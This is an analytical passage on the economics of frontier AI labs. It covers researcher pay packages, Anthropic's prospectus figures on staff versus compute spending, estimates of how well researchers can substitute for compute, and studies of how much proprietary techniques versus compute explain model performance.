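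Knowledge of rivals' recipes explains only some of Meta's hires. The researchers from OpenAI would have known a leading lab's methods. But Pang came from Apple, which was well behind in large language models, and Deitke had never worked at a frontier lab, so Meta must have wanted something else from them. Employers must also want something else from most of the new graduates on 5 million yuan, who have had little chance to learn a rival's recipe.

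### Future ideas and skill at large runs

Deitke's package best fits a bet on future ideas. He was known for research at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, including an open model that works with images and text. Payment over four years is only weak evidence of such a bet, because labs and other technology companies commonly spread share grants over four years whatever the employee's role.

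For other people, experience with large training runs seems to matter more. One headhunter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China could lead the training of a large model from scratch. ByteDance replaced the head of Seed, whose experience was mostly in search, recommendation and advertising, with Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind. ByteDance's founder reportedly took eight months to persuade Wu. People could learn the main ideas behind Gemini from papers, but few had helped train a model of that size.

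Anthropic's prospectus gives a reason such people are expensive. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes its warning that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", although a run can take months and cost many millions of dollars. Suppose a run costs $500 million and has a 10% chance of failing completely. Someone who cuts that chance to 5% saves the lab $25 million on average, without having a new idea. Like the value of an efficiency gain, this saving grows with the amount of compute.

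If skill at large runs is what labs need, the engineers who keep thousands of chips working together should earn about as much as the researchers. OpenAI's visa applications partly support this. The highest base salary for a hardware engineer was 81% of the highest for a researcher, and the lowest was slightly higher for hardware engineers than for researchers. Anthropic advertises up to $850,000 for senior software engineers, which is more than any researcher's base salary in OpenAI's filings. But some of these engineers may build products or design chips. The filings also leave out shares, and two people with $500,000 salaries could receive grants of $1 million and $20 million. According to IT之家's account of a Guardian report, the highest packages at OpenAI go to the researchers who build its leading models.

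Tulloch is hard to place in either group. He had spent more than a decade at Meta, much of it on the software systems that run machine learning, and later worked at OpenAI. Meta could have wanted him for his engineering, his ideas or both.

### Keeping people from rivals, and impressing investors

The clearest account of hiring to weaken a rival also comes from China. An employee of a large company told 36Kr that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important model researchers and tried to hire them all. If any refused to join, it would encourage them to start their own companies and would help them find investors. The company would get neither recipes nor ideas from researchers who did this, so its only obvious gain would be that the competitor lost them.

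An anonymous ByteDance employee said that in some core fields Seed deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. This is a single account, and the tactic makes sense only if the people are hard to replace. Part of what ByteDance spends on staff is therefore insurance against poaching, so dividing its research output by its payroll would understate what each researcher can do.

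A wish to take staff from rivals explains Meta's offers to OpenAI employees better than its offer to Deitke, whose small start-up was no threat. Meta also had an ordinary reason to hire from OpenAI, because it was trying to build a new team quickly and OpenAI had many experienced people.

The desire to impress investors explains less. A company that used high pay to impress them would want the amounts known, but Meta disputed the biggest figures. It was also profitable enough to fund its offers without outside money. OpenAI's London pay became public only because British law required the subsidiary to file accounts. Start-ups have more to gain from famous staff. When Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, left to found his own company, so many investors approached him that he turned most of them away. Even in his case, the attraction was his experience of training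 a model on more than 4,000 chips, when few people in China had used even 1,000.

### People who turn the money down

Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers. In July 2025 Dario Amodei said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. Anthropic assigns each employee to a level and pays people at the same level similarly, so a large raise for one person would have led others to ask for the same. He said some of his employees had rejected Meta's offers and would not talk to Mark Zuckerberg. He thought Meta was trying to buy commitment to the mission, which "cannot be bought". At the time, Meta had hired at least two people from Anthropic, both former Meta employees.

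Amodei was also recruiting when he said this, and his employees had financial reasons to stay. Anthropic was then worth about $170 billion. Shares worth $12 million at that valuation would have been worth roughly $100 million at the listing price in November 2026, or somewhat less after dilution from the new shares Anthropic sold to investors. Nobody could be sure of this in July 2025, but someone who expected Anthropic to grow quickly could have refused Meta's money without giving up much.

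Researchers elsewhere turn down higher pay too. According to World Journal, many stay with American labs despite larger Chinese offers, because they want to work on the most advanced models and have a life outside work. A senior engineer at Meta might accept a lower position to join Anthropic. In China, one doctoral student about to join a start-up chose a competitor that could get him a university post. A ByteDance researcher told 36Kr that he rejected a job because the company wanted one person to handle several unrelated problems, which suggested to him that its managers did not understand the work.

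These choices make pay harder to compare across labs. Suppose a researcher would join Anthropic for $5 million a year but would want $20 million to join Meta. The researcher would bring the same ideas to either lab, so the extra $15 million compensates for what they dislike about Meta. Part of Meta's high offers in 2025 may have compensated researchers for joining a lab that had fallen behind. Anthropic's lower pay may understate what its researchers are worth to it.

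The listing has created a different problem for Anthropic, which warns in its prospectus that staff who become wealthy may stop working. Just over half of its employees may now hold shares worth more than $10 million. According to Axios, Amodei has also worried that so much money could make it harder to keep people who care about the mission. Interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Fortune (2026) quotes one candidate who admitted they would not be happy. If another $5 million means little to a researcher who already has $50 million, Anthropic will have to offer more to keep them, even if their ideas are worth no more than before.

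## How labs divide spending between people and compute

A lab's budget is a better guide to how it weighs researchers against chips than its offer to one researcher, because the budget covers everything the lab bought. If Anthropic expected more progress from another $10 million of researchers than from another $10 million of compute, it could move money from compute to researchers. Anthropic's prospectus contains the most detailed public figures on how a frontier lab divides its spending.

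### Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure between January and June 2026, according to Financial Express (2026). The company runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates the amount by subtraction. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, cost at most $640 million. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier. This is research compute in a broad sense, since it includes the final training of models that Anthropic sells.

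Staff cost about $3.1 billion in the same six months, based on subtracting the third quarter from TechRadar's nine-month total. Stock compensation made up $2.2 billion of this, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). The other $0.9 billion covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

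Even $3.1 billion is too low for staff costs in the half-year, because it leaves out the share awards tied to the listing. If Anthropic had listed on June 30, it would have recorded $2.9 billion for them at once. Part of that sum was for work done before 2026, so the true cost is between $3.1 billion and $6 billion.

| What counts as spending on staff | Amount | Per dollar of research compute |
|---|---|---|
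| Cash pay, benefits and taxes | $0.9 billion | $0.15 |
| The same plus recorded share costs | $3.1 billion | $0.52 |
| The same plus all the unrecorded awards | $6.0 billion | $1.01 |

These figures cover everyone from scientists to salespeople. If researchers and engineers accounted for half the cost, Anthropic spent between 26 and 51 cents on them, including shares, for each dollar of research compute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that the workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 30, 2026. Research compute in the first half of 2026 came to $1.1 million per employee, even using the September headcount, which is too high for that period.

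Outsiders could not make this comparison before the prospectus. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, but could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, a 2024 Epoch AI study by Ben Cottier and colleagues put researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training models. Based on the $3.1 billion figure, staff also made up about a third of Anthropic's combined spending on staff and research compute. The match may be a coincidence, since the 2024 estimate covered only researchers.

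OpenAI's figures are rougher. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's total costs at $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft, the company's largest supplier of compute. If 4,000 employees received the average share award of $1.5 million that Fore reported, the awards would cost about $6 billion a year, or 35 cents for each dollar paid to Microsoft. Anthropic's recorded share costs were 25 cents for each dollar it spent on all its compute. But the OpenAI figures may cover different periods, and OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, so the comparison shows little more than that both labs spend much more on compute than on shares for staff.

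### What a share implies about small changes

If a lab gets its research at the lowest possible cost, the last dollar it spends on staff adds as much to research as the last dollar it spends on compute. Its spending shares then measure how much its research would grow with more of either. Staff took about 34% of Anthropic's combined spending on staff and research compute, so 1% more staff would cost 0.34% of that budget and should add about 0.34% to its research. By the same reasoning, 1% more research compute should add about 0.66%.

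Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if a lab doesn't spend its money in the best way, the shares still reflect what it believes about the two inputs. Shortages are a bigger problem for Anthropic's figures, because its spending on compute probably understates what that compute was worth to it. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had. Each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in about $6.80 of revenue. Extra capacity might have earned less than that average, but Anthropic probably gave up a lot of revenue by keeping chips for research. If those chips were worth twice what it paid for them, the staff share would drop from 34% to 21%.

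These shares also apply only to small changes, so they don't show what would happen if a lab had ten times as many researchers and the same chips.

### How easily people can replace compute

A lab with more researchers but no more chips might make up for the shortage by designing its experiments more carefully and testing more ideas on small models. Or the new researchers might just wait in line for the same chips. Economists describe both possibilities with a constant-elasticity production function:

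research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is researchers' labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is σ, so if compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a lab that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per researcher. People and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

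When compute gets cheaper, a lab buys more of it but pays less for each unit. The larger σ is, the more the lab buys, so the change in compute's share of spending reveals σ. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion on researchers and $5 billion on research compute, and the price of compute halves. If σ is 2, the lab uses four times as much compute per researcher. At half the price, it spends $2 on compute for each $1 of wages, so compute's share rises from 50% to 67%. If σ is 0.5, the lab uses only 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share falls to 41%.

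| Elasticity (σ) | Compute's share after its price halves | Research effort with ten times the researchers and the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 4.3 times as much |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.8 times as much |
| 0 | 33% | no change |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited number of researchers could at most double this lab's research effort, because compute would become the limit. Unlimited compute with the same researchers could also at most double it, so a low elasticity doesn't show which of the two is in short supply.

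Actual price changes are harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic obtained $5 billion of compute capacity through short-term commitments that cost significantly more than its multiyear contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Its compute bill rose from roughly $5.6 billion the previous quarter to about $10 billion, while staff costs fell slightly, so compute's share of the two rose from 75% to 85%. Revenue also grew, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A share that rises with the price normally suggests that people can't easily replace compute, but the evidence is weaker here because much of the extra compute probably went to serving customers, which hiring researchers would not have helped with.

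### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how labs responded to changing prices. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. Their data cover OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for parts of the period from 2014 to 2024, with one observation per lab per year and 27 in total. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, and allowed for permanent differences between labs.

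Much of the data required guesswork. Whitfill and Wu took average wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts for the years they could, and otherwise from job advertisements, visa records and sites such as Glassdoor. Their headcounts include people who do no research. They used cloud companies' rental rates for the price of compute. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much for research as for training its models, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

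They estimated the elasticity at 2.58, which would mean that people can readily replace compute. In the example above, halving the price of compute would raise compute's share of spending from 50% to 75%.

Their other version counts experiments near the size of the lab's largest models instead of raw compute. Small tests can mislead, so a lab may need bigger ones as its models grow. If the price of compute halves while the largest model takes ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. In this version, the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although in theory the elasticity can't be negative. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

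The two versions differ on how much a lab can learn from small experiments. OpenAI forecast parts of GPT-4's performance from runs at a thousandth of full scale. If a lab could judge every new method that way, it could run a thousand small tests for the price of one full-size run, and researchers who designed good tests could make up for a lack of chips. But if many improvements disappear at full scale, the lab has to pay for the large runs no matter who designs them.

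Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their results. The raw-compute version uses relatively better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of each lab's models to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely. They also warn that the full-size version could be badly wrong. They assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, so every lab can run the same number of full-size experiments each year. The data therefore can't show whether labs ran fewer experiments when experiments became more expensive.

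The one-third figure is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, 27 times the one-third that Whitfill and Wu assumed for the same company and year. Some of the gap may come from different definitions. An error that stayed the same over time would not affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but a ratio that changed between 2014 and 2024 would.

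Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. Using only DeepMind, which had the best wage data, they got 2.30 with raw compute and almost exactly zero with full-size experiments. With data from 2020 onwards, the raw-compute estimate was 1.49, but so uncertain that the true value could easily be below 1. When they calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate fell to 0.89, which would make people and compute weak complements. The estimate near zero held up better, but every version relies on the same one-third assumption.

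Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Labs used far more compute per employee in 2024 than in 2014, and although compute had become cheaper, that may not have been the main reason. Labs had also come to believe that larger models would work, and investors gave them the money to build them. In the raw-compute calculation, that growth would count as a response to prices, making the elasticity look too high. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for such effects by using variation in local wages for skilled workers instead of the labs' own wages, and got similar results. The correction doesn't work if local wages rose over the same years as belief in large models.

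Their model also treats all researchers as alike, which matters for any argument about star salaries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If a model adds up units of research labour, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford. An elasticity from such a model could measure how well a lab can replace chips with average staff, but not with a researcher like Radford.

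### How labs could find out

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, called Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They cited the quality of the data and the unresolved question of whether research needs more experimental compute as models get larger.

It proposes that labs experiment on themselves by giving teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute. Random assignment would separate cause from effect, because a team's resources would no longer depend on its prospects or its managers' beliefs. It would also be expensive, since some teams would get fewer chips or colleagues than their projects deserve. A cheaper version would vary how much work AI systems do instead of the number of people.

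The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Teams that work in parallel may duplicate each other's results, so even doubling both may not double progress. The answer about doubling both is therefore needed as a baseline for the other two.

Managers would have to answer very precisely for this to work. For the lab in the earlier example, which spends equal amounts on people and compute, doubling the researchers would raise research effort by 46% if the elasticity is 2 and by 33% if it is 0.5. Few managers could tell those increases apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would distinguish the cases much better, since effort would be 4.3 times as high with an elasticity of 2 and 1.8 times as high with 0.5. But hardly anyone has seen a lab grow that much without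 adding chips. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in 21 months, and its compute grew too.

Labs could also help by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report R&D spending on staff, experiments and running AI models for research, with staff broken down by seniority and into researchers and engineers. They found no public data on what labs spend running models for research.

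### Compute that does researchers' work

That last item is becoming important because labs now use compute to do work that employees used to do. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, first exceeded its monthly staff costs (excluding shares) in April 2026. By September that value was more than 250 times what it had been in January.

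Anthropic's staff costs, excluding shares, averaged about $150 million a month in the first half of the year. Running Claude costs Anthropic much less than customers pay for it. If the ratio of running cost to price is the same for internal use as for customers' use, internal use priced at $150 million costs about $22 million to run. Research compute cost about $1 billion a month in total, so Claude's work was still a small part of it in April, though it may have become a much larger part since. In a July 2026 announcement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

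Chips that run Claude while it writes code belong with labour in the production function, and those that test new training methods with research compute, but company accounts combine the two. A lab could replace half its programmers with AI systems and report a sharp rise in compute's share of spending, even if it ran the same experiments as before. Whitfill and Wu largely avoided this problem because their data end in 2024, but anyone who repeats their study with 2026 figures will have to separate the two uses.

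Tadepalli does separate them, in a model where compute is used to run AI researchers and the amount available for experiments has no effect. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, so tasks that only people can do eventually hold back the rest. Under that assumption, the people who can do those tasks may become more valuable as AI takes over the others, while staff make up a shrinking share of the budget.

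### Large compute bills and high pay

Ideas can be very valuable even when a lab spends heavily on compute. If the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is right, most of a lab's R&D compute goes to experiments, many of which test ideas, so much of the compute is a cost of producing ideas. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on researchers and $9 billion on compute, and the researchers find methods that double its compute efficiency. Staff make up only 10% of the budget, but without their methods the lab would need another $9 billion of compute to get the same result.

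Labs can also have reason to pay researchers highly when compute is the bottleneck. In Epoch AI's example, a very good researcher gets insights from two out of ten large experiments, and an exceptional one gets them from three. If each experiment costs $50 million, the very good researcher would need five more, at a cost of $250 million, to get a third insight. The lab could therefore pay the exceptional researcher far more. If each experiment cost $5 million, the exceptional researcher would save the lab only $25 million.

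## How much of the difference between models secret techniques explain

A lab with better methods than its rivals should get better models from the same compute. Outsiders can check this roughly by testing models and estimating how much compute each one took. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models. They concluded that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that companies' own techniques matter mainly for making smaller models more efficient.

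### One equation for 809 models

The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Mertens and colleagues measured their ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for guessing. They estimated training compute as six operations per parameter for each word-piece of training text. Companies seldom publish these numbers for large closed models, so for those the study relies on estimates from a website, LifeArchitect.ai. The equation is

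log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. According to the equation, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

The period effect, which Mertens and colleagues call shared progress, measures how much better models became at a given level of compute after the first year of the data. The developer effect, which they call "secret sauce", measures how much better a company's models are than those of small developers. The remainder covers all other differences between models.

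Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute multiplier. The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, which means a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a similar model in late 2024.

Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the ten major developers. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress 3% to 10%. Big labs train the biggest models, so the share for compute or developer depends on which enters the calculation first. Mertens and colleagues averaged the shares over every possible order, a method called Shapley decomposition.

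Between 32% and 47% of the variation between models remains unexplained. Even with developer and date accounted for, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. A company that could reliably repeat its best results would gain a great deal, which is a reason to value know-how and judgment.

### Which companies come out ahead

The developer effects contradict the claim that all companies get the same results from the same compute. But the companies with the largest effects are not the ones best known for secrecy and high pay. This table converts the published coefficients into compute:

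| Developer | Compute efficiency relative to small developers | Clearly different from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61x | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60x | Yes |
| 01.AI, a Chinese start-up | 23x | Yes |
| xAI | 13x | No |
| OpenAI | 10x | No |
| Anthropic | 9x | No |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7x | Yes |
| Google | 6x | Yes |
| Meta | 5x | Barely |
| DeepSeek | 2x | No |

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so uncertain that their true advantage over small developers could be zero. The three also differ little from one another. The largest gap, between xAI and Anthropic, is about 1.5x, or about 3x in a separate regression on large models alone. The 1.5x gap is close to the 2x that sceptics allowed in the Llama 3 debate.

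A developer effect can include more than secret techniques. Nvidia's Minitron 4B was the smallest model from any major developer to score at least 15%. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the smaller version on the larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. The study's compute figure for Minitron, about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, matches the retraining alone. Training the larger model took roughly 300 times as much compute. Nvidia published the method, so it wasn't a secret.

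Mertens and colleagues report that the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold between an early Google model and Nvidia's Minitron, but it would have risen if they had included the compute used to train the larger model Minitron was made from. Nvidia already had that larger model, so making Minitron took little additional compute. Another company would have had to train or obtain a large model first.

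Microsoft's lead may have a similar source. Its small Phi models learned partly from synthetic text written by larger models. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, researchers typically count only the compute used to train the small model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a lab with little compute can use it more efficiently by training on the outputs of better-funded labs' models, copying those labs' innovations, or improving its own algorithms and data faster than they do. All three would raise the lab's developer effect, but only the last requires the lab to come up with new ideas.

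The small developers are also an odd baseline, because many of them adapt an existing model such as Llama instead of training one from scratch. About 770 of the models derive from 211 base models. A hobbyist's version of Llama counts as the hobbyist's work, although most of its ability comes from Meta's recipe, so Meta's advantage over small developers looks smaller than it is.

### Secrets that spread or change

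A developer effect is fixed for the whole period, so it captures only advantages that last. Suppose one lab makes every discovery in the field and doubles its compute efficiency each year, and its rivals copy each discovery after six months. The lab is always half a year ahead, which gives it a developer effect of only about 1.4x. The yearly doubling counts as shared progress, even though every discovery behind it began as the lab's secret.

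If a lab's advantage appears in one model and disappears by the next, most of that advantage is counted in the remainder, as Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. The remainder also contains luck, specialisation and errors in the data, so nobody can use it to measure the value of short-lived secrets.

Some of the errors are large. The study's figure for DeepSeek's V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, is about 18 times too high. It matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word-piece through a few specialised parts of the network and so uses only about 37 billion parameters at a time. To do 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported, its chips would have had to run at about three times their maximum speed. The error helps explain why DeepSeek, which is known for training cheaply, comes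 last in the table.

### The frontier comparison

The claim about the frontier is based on two models. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the first year, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last period. The score rose from 30% to 85%, and they estimate that training compute grew almost 5,000-fold. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute.

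The change in log-odds between the models is easier to interpret than these percentages. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and the switch from Meta to OpenAI 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than Llama 2 70B did.

But OpenAI had released a better model, GPT-4, four months before Llama 2 70B came out in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 25 times as many as Llama 2 70B. Starting from GPT-4 reduces the growth in compute from 5,000-fold to about 200-fold. It also makes the developer effect cancel out, since OpenAI trained both models. The calculated contribution of OpenAI's secrets would then be zero, however good they were.

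The result also depends on how much extra compute helps. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, compared with 0.79 in the full sample. That regression also gives different period and developer effects. Here is how much each factor would add to the log-odds of GPT-4.5:

| Starting model | Regression | Compute | Shared progress | Developer |
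|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | All models | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | All models | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Large models | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 | Large models | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Compute is the largest factor in every row, but in the last it is only slightly ahead of shared progress. The lower rows may understate compute's contribution, because errors in the compute figures tend to make compute look less useful than it is. But the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate and could be too high. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would have grown only 20-fold since GPT-4 and would add 1.0 even in the regression on all models. GPT-4.5 did poorly for its estimated compute, which could mean either that the estimate is too high or that the model is inefficient.

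Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and again found that compute contributed most at the frontier. But the final model in that version is DeepSeek V3. With the corrected figure, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, yet it scored 73%, compared with 30% for Llama. The extra compute would explain about a quarter of that improvement. Part of the rest came from distillation, because DeepSeek also trained V3 on outputs from one of its reasoning models.

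So the study supports the claim that compute was the largest single source of progress at the frontier, but not that compute accounts for 80–90% of that progress. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, compute's share was somewhat lower (75% for the first model and 73% for the last), and developer effects mattered somewhat more.

Even a reliable estimate of the share of the difference that secret techniques explain would not measure the marginal value of an idea. If every lab used the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the differences between their models, though no lab could train a model without it. A secret that doubles compute efficiency adds only 0.24 to the log-odds, a tenth of the rise between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. But it would raise a model's score from 70% to about 75%, or halve the cost of training a model that scores 70%.

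### Removing improvements one at a time

In an experiment, researchers can change one method and keep everything else the same, which they can't do when comparing finished models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such experiments on small models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Neil Thompson worked on both this study and the one by Mertens and colleagues, so the two groups aren't independent.

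Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They varied one component of a small transformer at a time, such as how it encodes word positions or how it adjusts its parameters during training, and measured how much compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half.

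The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, gives 21.7x. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes in one model, they measured only 7.9x. If labs' secrets overlap similarly, a lab with ten secrets worth 1.5x each has much less than the 58x advantage you would get by multiplying them.

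### Gains that grow with compute

These small gains seem to leave most of the 22,000x unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained models of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, to see whether any of the gains grew with compute. They fitted the results to the formula

avoidable error = A × compute^(−α)

Avoidable error is the prediction error beyond the minimum set by the unpredictability of text, and a larger α means it falls faster as compute grows. The measured α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The two α values imply that this ratio grows about 2.4 times with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017, when Google published the transformer, gives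 a ratio of about 77.

A transformer with several older components had an α of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so most of the later improvements helped small and large models about equally.

The other gain that grew came from correcting how labs divided compute between larger models and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the amount of text should grow as fast as the size of the model. At large scales, the benefit of following the newer advice grows with compute.

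Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gave a 352x gain, the corrected balance gave 3.7x, and everything else gave 2.6x. The combined gain is about 3,360x, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain from the whole decade of algorithmic progress might be only about 20x.

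Both of the large improvements were public ideas, so they are evidence that ideas can matter enormously to the field, but not that secret ideas do. The study couldn't include methods that labs never published, and it covers innovations only up to 2023.

### Why ideas and compute are hard to separate

When an idea helps more at larger scale, nobody can say how much of the progress came from the idea and how much from compute. Suppose a new method is equivalent to 10 times more compute at a lab's present scale, and to 100 times more once the lab has 1,000 times as much compute. Adding both the method and the extra chips is then equivalent to multiplying the lab's present compute by 100,000. Multiplying their separate gains, 10 and 1,000, gives only 10,000. The remaining factor of ten requires both the method and the chips, so any division of the credit between them is arbitrary.

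Mertens and colleagues' main equation leaves out that extra factor because it assumes that a better method is worth the same multiple at every scale. They tested this assumption by allowing the effect of compute to differ between periods. The effect was about 25% larger in the last period than in the first, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change or a much bigger one. For comparison, α is 39% larger for the transformer than for the LSTM. Their estimate of compute's contribution also includes the value of old ideas such as the transformer, because nearly all modern language models use it.

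The measured speed of progress then depends on which older model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same method. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

Large labs already save more money than small ones from the same percentage gain, and gains that grow with scale give them a further reason to pay for ideas. Ideas with such gains may also be harder to keep secret. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that more compute makes these improvements easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so someone would have discovered the transformer by now. If that holds for newer methods, rivals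 with similar budgets could find a lab's best secret without a leak.

### Objections to the experiments

Epoch AI's main criticism is that the experiments were tiny. They stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, but the conclusions are about models up to 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues checked how much this matters by changing the gap between the two values of α by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x, but the two large improvements still accounted for most of it.

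Forethought thinks the study may understate how much gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs gave a 2x gain for models of any size. Forethought cites one study that found a 7x gain at 10²² operations and another that found 20x at 10²⁰, with the gain growing with compute in both. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought also calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of that slower improvement comes from the transformer.

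Better training data is the main rival explanation, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that improvements in public datasets since 2019 contributed more than improvements in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a recent open model. The oldest dataset contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest ones draw on far more of the web and can use a trained classifier to pick out the most useful text. Patel and Han say it would be naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

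Even Meta and DeepSeek kept their training text secret, which is significant if data is this important. A good way to filter text is an idea, but labs also buy data, and Epoch AI puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. A lab with better text may have paid more for it rather than discovered anything.

### Reasoning models

We can learn little from this evidence about the models that labs sell now. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. When they added these models back, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

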